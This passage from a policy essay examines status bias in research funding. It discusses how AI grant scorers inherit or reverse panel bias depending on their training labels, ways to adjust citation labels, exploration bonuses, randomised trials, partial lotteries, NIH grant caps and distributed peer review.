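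Two of Cowgill's other results matter for funders. A model can score unknown applicants lower and still help them, if the panel would have marked them down even more. The models that reduce bias most tend to match past decisions poorly, which is another reason not to choose a scorer by how well it matches those decisions.

### Which outcome the model learns from

Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the same biased panel can produce models with opposite biases, depending on the training label.

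Suppose that project quality follows the same normal distribution for known and unknown applicants, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The panel can judge quality perfectly, but it funds known applicants above 5.5 and unknown ones only above 6. The model's only input is whether an applicant is known.

| What the model learns to predict | Known applicants | Unknown applicants |
|---|---|---|
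| Quality of the funded projects | 6.14 | 6.53 |
| Whether the panel funded the proposal | 31% | 16% |
| Quality, counting rejected proposals as zero | 1.9 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the model favours unknown applicants, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The more biased the panel, the more the model favours the people the panel was biased against. In the other two rows, the model inherits the panel's bias. Rambachan and Roth found the same pattern when they simulated different degrees of police bias using New York search records.

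The "la Caixa" screen learns from reviewers' scores, which resembles the second row. Its developers plan to count screened-out proposals as bad, which resembles the third. A scorer trained on the results of funded projects would be closer to the first row, though it would also be wrong, because it would favor unknown applicants when the two groups are equally good.

### Do citations meet the conditions?

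Bias reversal requires a fair measure of the outcome, but citations partly reflect status. In the table, a visibility bonus of more than 0.38 points for known applicants would cancel the reversal.

Cowgill extends his own model to cover unfair outcome measures. In the example where the panel picks the unknown group 40 per cent of the time, the model again favours the well-known group if the records undervalue the unknown group's successes by more than a quarter. If the records are unfair enough, no amount of inconsistency in the panel's choices can prevent this.

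The real discount may be near that level for some papers and far below it for others. The honour that Azoulay and colleagues studied raised citations of recent papers by about a third, so comparable papers without the honour received about a quarter fewer citations. It had almost no effect on older papers. The discount could be larger for scientists who have never won anything, since the comparison left them out.

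Citations have one advantage over grant outcomes because rejected papers can still earn them. Rasool and colleagues looked at 211 papers that reviewers had rejected but that later gathered at least 29 citations. Their citation-trained scorer rated about 20 of these papers (9.5 per cent) at 7 or more out of 10, while the original reviewers rated only 3 (1.4 per cent) that highly. Some of the difference is leniency, since the scorer's ratings averaged 0.87 points higher than the reviewers' on a larger set of rejected papers. The researchers didn't check how the scorer treats different institutions, so the papers it rated highly may have come mostly from well-known laboratories.

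### Adjusting the labels

Training data are usually the main cause of bias in a model's predictions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in *Biased Programmers?* after giving programmers different data, incentives and reminders about bias. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data came from programmers working harder when they had it.

One way to improve citation data is to adjust it for the author's position. A developer estimates how many citations a paper would be expected to get, given its institution, its authors' past record, its field and its year, and then trains the scorer on the difference between the actual and expected counts. A paper then gets a high label only if it was cited more than others from the same position.

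This works well if prestige brings only visibility, but it over-corrects if prestigious institutions also do better work. Suppose papers from leading universities have an average quality of 6, other papers have an average of 5, and a leading university's name adds 1 point of visibility. The expected citation scores are then 7 and 5.

| Paper | True quality | Citation score | Adjusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
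| A, leading university | 6.5 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| B, other university | 6.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| C, leading university | 5.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

The right order is A, B, C. Citations wrongly put C above B, and the adjusted labels wrongly put B above A.

Raw citation counts overrate papers from leading universities by the visibility bonus. The full adjustment, which removes the whole citation gap between the groups, underrates those papers by the real difference in quality. It therefore reduces the error between the groups only if visibility explains more than half of the gap. Subtracting just the visibility bonus would give the right order, but the developer would have to know how large that bonus is.

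Adjusting for an author's past record is even riskier. If all of a scientist's papers are excellent, each will get about as many citations as her record predicts, so the adjusted labels will make them look average.

Natural experiments can help measure the bonus. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) uses papers that were published in two different journals. The text is the same, so a difference in citations between the copies can show how much the journal adds. Developers could subtract an estimate like this and keep the rest of the gap. This is harder to do for universities, because a paper rarely appears under two of them.

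Adjustments for field and year are easier to justify but have much less effect. Rasool and colleagues trained one version of their scorer on raw citations and another on citations relative to papers from the same field and year. The rank correlation with the relative measure was 0.623 for the first version and 0.641 for the second. Neither version corrected for institutions or authors' records.

A stricter method would be to train a judge only on pairs of papers by the same professor, which Tong and colleagues used only for testing. The judge would have less chance to learn that one professor's papers attract more attention than another's. But its training data would also contain no direct evidence about which professor does better work, which is part of what a funder wants to know.

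### Labels that don't depend on fame

Developers could avoid the problem by training the scorer on something other than citations. The best-developed alternative is a record of what happened when people tried an idea.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of methods that AI researchers had compared on the same benchmarks, and labelled each pair by which method won on more of them. After training on 6,000 pairs, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time performed close to chance.

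On 45 pairs about language technology, the system was also right more often than the majority vote of five human experts, at 64.4 per cent against 48.9 per cent. In a sample this small, that difference of seven pairs could be chance. On a set of unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, the system was right 63.6 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested directly for status bias by adding the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the *losing* ideas. If the system had favoured famous names, its accuracy should have fallen, but it hardly changed. This is encouraging, although a laboratory's name at the end of a summary is a weaker cue of status than a CV.

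These labels aren't perfectly neutral. The results come from published papers, whose authors usually want their own method to win, and well-funded groups can afford to try more ideas. A benchmark also tests only whether a method works, not whether the question was worth asking.

Later studies suggest that good outcome data can matter more than a bigger model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards matched or outperformed leading models, though only in language technology. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of untried experiments by 0.27. Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could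 help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning.

The difficulty for funders is that each label is expensive. Each record in those experiments took about 66 hours of computing on one high-end chip. A $1.3 million R01 grant from the NIH produces only one outcome, and no benchmark can score it.

A scorer could also be trained on whether findings replicate, since an author's fame doesn't make a finding more reproducible. But famous findings are more likely to attract a replication attempt. Many reliable results are also unimportant, so a scorer trained only on replication might favour safe projects.

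Developers could also give extra weight to papers that the field ignored at first and cited heavily later, as happened with Mendel's. This would teach a scorer what early readers tend to miss. However, these labels take decades to collect and leave out good work that nobody rediscovered.

Expert re-reading would be slower than counting citations but easier to control. Experts would read old papers or proposals without names, journals or citation counts and judge what they contributed. Each paper would need several readers. If readers agree only as well as UKRI's reviewers do, a single reader's scores would correlate at 0.49 with the readers' shared verdict, while the average of ten readers' scores would correlate at 0.87. Even ten readers may recognise a famous paper, or prefer an idea because they know it later succeeded.

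### A bonus for uncertainty

Better labels don't help with proposals that never get funded, since these have no results to label. A funder can deal with this by deliberately funding some applicants for whom its scorer has little data.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two algorithms for choosing which job applicants to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of the prediction, so it preferred the less familiar of two applicants with the same predicted chance.

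Suppose that 30 per cent of 1,000 past projects from established groups succeeded, and 25 per cent of 20 projects from new groups did. The standard errors are about 1.4 and 9.7 percentage points. If each group's score is its success rate plus a bonus of one standard error, established groups score 31.4 and new groups 34.7, so the next grant goes to a new group. If new groups then complete another 200 projects with the same 25 per cent success rate, their score falls to 27.9 and they lose the preference, whereas a quota would stay in place regardless of the results.

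Li and colleagues used applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found far more people the company would hire, but the one without the bonus more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The bonus reversed this drop but led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than without it. Even when race, ethnicity and gender were hidden from it, the algorithm with the bonus chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

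The hiring rates are estimates, because the company only learned how applicants did if its recruiters had interviewed them. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from similar applicants who had been interviewed. They also checked the results using the company's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners, and reached the same conclusion. But the algorithm could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had chosen to interview, so the study didn't fully test exploration.

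Exploration is harder with grants than with interviews, because an interview is cheap and gives a result within weeks, while a project takes years. If the "la Caixa" Foundation reserved three of its roughly 34 grants a year for exploration, it would need more than eight years to fund 25 such projects, and even then the standard error of their success rate would be about ten percentage points. By then, the topics that were new at the start would no longer be new. Several funders could learn faster by pooling their results.

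A proposal can also be unfamiliar because it is confused, and applicants who knew about the bonus could write strange proposals to earn it. Human reviewers would still have to check that a proposal was sound.

Exploration also can't repair a biased label. If unknown scientists get fewer citations for equally good work, a funder that supports more of them will gather better evidence that they get fewer citations. The exploration bonus will shrink, and the scorer will again score known names higher, now with less uncertainty. A funder therefore needs a fairer measure of success before it explores.

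### Taking prestige out of the model

Removing names from the text is the simplest approach, but it works less well for famous authors. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well three models could name a paper's authors. The error rate was above 98 per cent for papers with two citations or fewer. In every combination of field and model, it fell as citations rose.

Hiding status during training can also shift the bias to other features, such as topic. Suppose that leading universities write 80 per cent of the papers on one topic and 20 per cent of those on another. The topics are equally good, but a leading university's name adds 1 point to a paper's citation score. A model trained without university names will learn to score papers on the first topic 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points higher, which puts everyone who works on the second at a disadvantage.

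A developer could instead include the university as an input during training, so that the model links the bonus to the university rather than to the topic, and then enter the same university for every new proposal it scores. This removes the false preference for the first topic. It also discards any real difference in quality that the university's name indicates and the text doesn't, so it can over-correct, just as adjusted labels can.

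Rambachan and Roth reach a similar conclusion about leaving group membership out of a model's inputs. If the other inputs fully determine group membership, leaving it out changes nothing. If they only partly determine it, leaving it out can help or hurt the group. In some cases, including group membership makes the model fairer to the group.

The predictor in *From Newborn to Impact* uses a partial version of this approach. It first estimates how much early exposure a paper will get, partly from the prestige of its journal or conference. It then predicts citations from that estimate and the paper's other features, without using the venue again. This greatly improved the ranking of the most-cited papers on one of two datasets, but the improvement on the other was small enough to be due to chance.

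But prestige still affects the prediction through the exposure estimate, and the second step also uses the authors' reputations. The researchers also mean something different by bias. They wanted to reduce errors on little-cited papers, and measured success by how well the system predicted raw citations. A scorer that ignored prestige would probably do worse on that test, because prestige helps predict citations.

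Developers can also try to remove information about an author's status from a model's internal calculations. They might train a small classifier to detect status from the model's internal numbers, then alter those numbers until the classifier fails. A stronger classifier may still detect status, and the change can remove useful information that correlates with it.

Search engines face a similar problem, since people click on results that are already popular. *InfoRank* (2024) counts a ranking as free of popularity bias if its estimate of an item's relevance doesn't depend on the item's past clicks. A funder could likewise require that scores not depend on past citations. But if good scientists tend to have more citations, a scorer that meets this requirement has to ignore part of what makes them good.

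### A trial with real grants

A funder cannot use past data to prove that any of these methods works, because the data contain neither a fair measure of quality nor the results of rejected proposals. A randomised trial could provide both.

Cowgill's experiment is a useful precedent. It randomly assigned candidates the algorithm approved to either an automatic interview or the usual screening. The interviewers didn't know which candidates the algorithm had chosen. However, the company could interview more people, whereas a funder with a fixed budget must turn down one proposal for each one it adds.

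In a grant trial, a panel and a citation-trained judge would assess every proposal separately. The funder would then assign each proposal at random to one of them and follow its verdict. The assignment changes the outcome only when the two disagree, so the funder would fund some proposals that the panel rejected and some that the judge rejected. It should also fund a few that both rejected. If it picks one in twenty of these at random, each result can represent twenty proposals in the analysis. A partial lottery, in which a funder draws at random among proposals that reviewers judged good enough, already provides some data of this kind.

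Several years later, experts would assess the results of every funded project, including those that led to no publications. They would not see names, institutions, journals, citation counts or how the project had been chosen. The most informative comparison would be between projects by unknown applicants that only the judge had picked and projects by well-known applicants that only the panel had picked. If the unknown applicants' projects were at least as good, and the judge had picked more unknown applicants overall than the panel had, the judge would have weakened the Matthew effect without lowering quality.

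The trial would need so many projects that several large funders would have to run it together. Suppose that experts rate 30 per cent of the panel's choices as strong and 40 per cent of the judge's. A funder would need about 350 projects that only the panel had picked and 350 that only the judge had picked to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At 34 grants a year, the "la Caixa" programme would take more than 20 years to fund that many, even if the panel and the judge never agreed. Detecting a difference of the same size between the judge's effects on known and unknown applicants would take about four times as many projects.

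The funders could test for status bias and concentration in a single round, but testing for a feedback loop would take at least two. Before the second round, they could retrain one copy of the judge on the projects it had picked and another on projects chosen at random, then have both copies score the same new proposals. If the first copy gave well-known applicants a larger advantage than the second did, a feedback loop would have begun.

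## Should research money be spread more widely, and do lotteries or caps do it better?

There is a good case for spreading research money more widely than the most selective funders do, but not for giving everyone an equal share. Caps on grants per person reduce concentration directly, while lotteries weaken the effect of small biases in reviewers' scores. A funder can use either without first making the scoring fairer.

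### The case for concentration

Merton thought that known names help readers find important work, and that scattered ideas take shape sooner when one person or group brings them together, as Freud did with ideas that many others had also had. He saw both as benefits of inequality, but they are mainly reasons to concentrate attention and apply less well to money. Readers can return to a paper they skipped because they didn't know the author, but an unknown scientist's project may never lead to a paper if a funder rejects it.

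In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the effect allocates credit fairly. In his view, a famous scientist's name makes a finding more trustworthy, so the scientist has earned the extra recognition. This holds only if success is a good sign of reliability. It was not near the Dutch funding line, where the narrow winners' later grants did not reflect better publication records.

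Funders can also argue that past success predicts future success. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, accept that it does, and that productivity differs greatly between scientists. They also report the argument that equal funding would discourage the best researchers. Small grants can't pay for some equipment, such as telescopes and particle accelerators. But many scientists can share a telescope, so the need for expensive equipment doesn't justify giving one person five grants.

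### Competent or lucky?

Heesen (2017), in *Academic superstars*, asks whether the most successful scientists are better than others or just luckier. If they are better, funders can use their records to find good people, but if they are just luckier, their past work doesn't help a funder predict how good their next project will be.

He shows that luck can dominate even when ability matters. Suppose 5 per cent of scientists succeed in 90 per cent of their experiments, everyone else succeeds in 80 per cent, and only those who succeed ten times in a row become stars. A good scientist has a 35 per cent chance of stardom and an average one 11 per cent. But average scientists are so much more common that they make up 85 per cent of the stars.

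A star's record is informative in this example, since 15 per cent of stars are good scientists, compared with 5 per cent of everyone. But stars will succeed in only slightly more of their next experiments than other scientists, 81.5 per cent compared with 80.4 per cent, which hardly justifies a large difference in funding.

Heesen's main model shows that attention can exaggerate real differences too. In the model, scientists choose which papers to read and prefer those that report more experiments. In a large enough community with two kinds of experiment, a paper that reports four runs of each gets on average at least eight times as many readers as one that reports a single run of each. A funder that gave out money in proportion to citations could therefore concentrate it too much, even if citations rank scientists correctly.

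One could test whether famous scientists do better research than unknown ones by comparing their next papers. Heesen thinks this cannot work, because only other scientists can judge the papers, and the Matthew effect makes them rate famous authors more highly. This seems too pessimistic, since judges could read the papers without seeing the authors' names, and for some research an experiment or benchmark can show which idea worked.

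### Do larger grants bring better returns?

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in three disciplines who won grants from the country's main science funder in 2002. They assumed that impact is proportional to funding raised to some power *b*. Doubling a researcher's funding would then double their impact if *b* is 1, but increase it by only 68 per cent if *b* is 0.75.

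| Estimated *b* | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Fortin and Currie concluded that many small grants produce more than a few big ones. Their results for total citations support this less strongly, because *b* was not significantly different from 1 in any of the three disciplines. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the variation between researchers on any measure. Researchers whose grants grew over the next four years did not, on average, have more impact.

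The study's best argument for small grants comes from this unpredictability. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect her best paper to get 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of someone with an average grant. But for the same money, a funder could give two researchers average grants, and her best paper got on average 14 per cent fewer citations than the better of their two best papers.

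Falling output per dollar doesn't by itself mean spreading money more widely would help. Suppose every scientist publishes two papers a year without a grant and one more for each $100,000. Doubling a $100,000 grant raises output from three papers to four, so papers per dollar fall. But moving $100,000 from a funded scientist to an unfunded one doesn't change total output, because the first publishes one fewer paper and the second publishes one more. Calling Bullshit, a site that teaches people to spot misleading uses of data, makes a related objection to a study of NIH funding. It argues that plotting both funding and output on logarithmic scales contributed to mistaken conclusions about diminishing returns.

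Other work on the NIH supports some limit on funding per investigator. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, an essay from 2018, puts the best return at around $400,000 a year per investigator and proposes a minimum and a maximum. It relies on two NIH studies that measured publications and citations per dollar. An earlier analysis, which Fortin and Currie cite, found that productivity levelled off above $700,000 a year. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that most studies find diminishing returns beyond some point, though few of these studies can separate the effect of the money from differences between its recipients.

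*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) used a survey of researchers to estimate that a more efficient allocation would be worth as much as an extra $14 billion a year, or about $60,000 per researcher. But an efficient allocation could still be very unequal.

Using citations as the outcome can bias these results in either direction. If famous scientists get extra citations for their names and also hold the largest grants, large grants look more productive than they are, and the true returns would diminish faster than the studies suggest. But Fortin and Currie credited each researcher with every paper that carried their name, regardless of who funded it. A scientist with a small grant who joins a large laboratory's project therefore gets full credit for the paper, which makes small grants look more productive. Citations also don't measure student training or new medicines,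 although one study that Fortin and Currie cite found that funding was also only weakly related to new drug approvals.

### How unequal should grants be?

Even with diminishing returns, equal shares may not be best. Suppose that output rises with the square root of funding and that one of two scientists produces twice as much as the other from the same grant. The best split gives the more productive scientist 80 per cent of the money, which produces 5 per cent more than an equal split. But if the funder mistakenly gives the 80 per cent to the other scientist, output is 16 per cent lower than with an equal split.

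How far a funder should concentrate its money depends on how well it can judge people. It would have to pick the right person at least 74 per cent of the time for the 80–20 split to be worthwhile. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, the best split is 63 to 37. Two UKRI reviewers agree on which of two proposals is better only 58 per cent of the time, although a twofold difference in ability should be easier to see than the difference between two typical proposals.

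### Drawing lots

Because reviewers can't rank all the good proposals, a partial lottery leaves some of the choice to chance. In the two-step version, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Panels read anonymous six-page applications and decide whether each is viable and could transform its field. Those that pass get random numbers, and the council funds them in that order until the money runs out.

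The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tried a lottery in which reviewers first fund the few proposals they agree are outstanding, and a draw then decides among the other good ones. The British Academy has drawn lots among small-grant applications that met its quality standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only when its panels can't separate proposals close to the funding line.

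The size of the pool matters a great deal. Suppose that a funder can support one proposal in ten, that half the applicants are well known, and that reviewers score them 0.3 standard deviations higher than other applicants for work of the same quality. Suppose also that scores correlate at 0.5 with quality within each group.

| Proposals that enter the draw | How much likelier well-known applicants are to win | Average quality of winners, in standard deviations above the mean |
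|---|---|---|
| None (the top tenth win) | 70% | 0.87 |
| Top 30 per cent | 42% | 0.57 |
| Top half | 27% | 0.39 |
| All | 0% | 0 |

A lottery reduces status bias without removing it, because reviewers still choose who enters. It also lowers average quality, though perhaps by less than in the table. In one analysis of NIH grants, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, review scores predicted success only among the top 2 per cent. Between the top 2 and 20 per cent, they were barely better than guessing. If so, drawing lots within that range would lower quality very little. The finding would also support the three-step version, unless the top 2 per cent did well partly because the applicants were already well known.

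Lotteries may not save applicants much work. In a survey, American researchers reported spending an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the National Science Foundation, or 1,160 hours per grant if one in ten succeeds. Applicants in pilot lotteries spent as long on their proposals as before, although in theory people should put less effort into a contest that luck partly decides. The pilots mainly saved work for the panels, which no longer had to rank the good proposals.

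Applicants are divided about lotteries. In a survey of 126 Explorer Grant applicants, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for that kind of grant, but only 40 per cent favoured one for other kinds. Applicants who had won a grant were the most enthusiastic.

None of this shows whether lotteries produce better research. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders on such experiments, has published a paper on whether randomised trials of lotteries are feasible. Comparing the winners and losers of a draw would show a grant's effect on a career more cleanly than a near-miss comparison, because only chance separates the two groups. But it would not show whether a panel would have chosen better projects. To test that, a funder would have to assign some proposals to a lottery and others to normal ranking, then compare the results.

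### Limiting grants per person

A cap limits how many grants one person can hold, which a lottery doesn't do. In 2017 the NIH proposed a cap called the Grant Support Index, which assigned points to each kind of grant and limited each investigator to 21 points, the equivalent of three standard R01 grants. According to the NIH, this would have affected about 6 per cent of its investigators and freed enough money for about 1,600 new awards.

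The NIH dropped its proposed grant cap within months. FABBS's *NIH Scraps Grant Support Index, Announces Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017) reports that scientists objected to how the plan measured research impact and feared it would discourage teamwork and complex clinical trials. The NIH instead planned to set aside $1.1 billion over five years for early- and mid-career researchers whose proposals had narrowly missed funding, according to Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*. This would help researchers just below the funding cutoff without taking grants from the best-funded ones.

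In June 2026 the NIH tried again with a simpler plan. Its *Request for Information* (2026) proposes a limit of two, three or four research project grants at a time.

| Limit | Investigators above it in 2025 | Money freed | New grants this could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 1,900 |
| Three | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 3,020 |
| Two | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 5,230 |

NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that, of nearly 3,300 responses, 40 per cent opposed the cap, 27 per cent supported it and 32 per cent were mixed. These people chose to respond, so they may not represent scientists in general. The opposition was not absolute, since a third of the opponents said they preferred a limit of four. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, supported a limit of three if the NIH counts shared grants as fractions and exempts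 some infrastructure. In August the NIH was still considering the responses.

The simplest objection is that the plan counts grants rather than dollars, so it would allow two large grants but might not allow four small ones. About 750 responses suggested capping dollars instead. A laboratory head could also transfer a grant to a junior colleague on paper and keep control of the work. The proposal includes an example in which an assistant professor with similar research takes over a grant so that a colleague can stay under the limit. The assistant professor could gain real independence from this, or could hold the grant in name only.

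A cap also leaves the choice of new winners to the same panels. If they favour well-known applicants, the money may go from scientists with five grants to those with one, and people with none may get little of it. A cap doesn't guarantee more grants overall, either. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the number of NIH research project grants fell in both 2025 and 2026. Combining a cap with a lottery would limit how much one person can hold and weaken the advantage of a known name.

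### Letting applicants review each other

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies also scores a few of the competing proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. UKRI is extending the method to more of its busiest competitions after what it calls promising trials by its social science and biological science research councils.

The extra reviews could make scores more reliable. If applicants agree with each other as much as UKRI's usual reviewers do, the average of three scores correlates at 0.70 with reviewers' shared verdict, and the average of eight at 0.85. But if most applicants favour famous names, that preference is part of the shared verdict, and averaging more scores will reproduce it more faithfully. Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. Distributed review mainly eases the shortage of reviewers, and it does little about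 the Matthew effect unless the funder also hides applicants' names.

### Questions nobody is ready to answer

Lotteries and caps can help only people who have a competitive proposal to submit. Trattner and LaRosa argue that many worthwhile questions never become competitive proposals because nobody has paid for the necessary data, measures or partnerships. They expect AI to make this worse, because when any applicant can produce polished prose, panels will rely more on preliminary results and past delivery. Those often depend on earlier funding, so neglected topics will continue to be overlooked.

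They propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. In their example of a language with few speakers, such a grant might pay for a first dataset, after which the researcher could compete for a full grant. They also want universities to support this early work and to account for the research it makes possible.

This is a persuasive account of why the most important topics aren't always the most ready for research, although some topics are neglected because they are unpromising. A small grant is a cheap way to find out whether a neglected topic is promising. It can also support work on a question that nobody has yet turned into a proposal, which the exploration bonus can't do because it only favours unfamiliar proposals. Someone still has to choose who gets the preparation grants, and asking for a strong record or early results at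 that stage would recreate the problem.

### Combining an AI scorer with a lottery

An AI scorer could remove weak proposals before the draw in a partial lottery, which would make its exact ranking matter less. In the earlier model of two equally good groups, *g* measured how sharply a funder favours high scores. If the scorer's bias is small and the funder supports one proposal in ten, replacing a strict AI ranking with a draw among the top half would cut *g* from about 2.2 to 1. If 80 per cent of the difference in funding carried over into citations, the gap between the groups would then shrink each round instead of growing.

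But applicants would still need a high enough AI score to enter the lottery. If the scorer were as accurate as Gemma was on UKRI proposals, removing the lower-scoring half would exclude nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers rate highest. The lottery also would not help applicants whom similar models screen out at several funders, and the funder still would not know which exclusions were mistakes.

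A weighted lottery avoids this by keeping every applicant in the draw. The funder could give three tickets to proposals in the top third of the AI scores, two to the middle third and one to the bottom third. Under the assumptions in the lottery table, well-known applicants would be only 11 per cent more likely to win, but the winners' average quality would be just 0.18 standard deviations above the mean. People would also have to check that proposals were sound before the draw, or the funder would sometimes pay for projects that could not work.

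A cheaper compromise is to use the scorer to remove only the lowest-scoring tenth of proposals, have people check those without knowing that the scorer rejected them, and enter a random few of them in the draw regardless. Reviewers could still fund the outstanding proposals before the draw, as at the Volkswagen Foundation. An AI scorer should not choose these proposals, because its preferences would then entirely determine which ones were funded without a draw.
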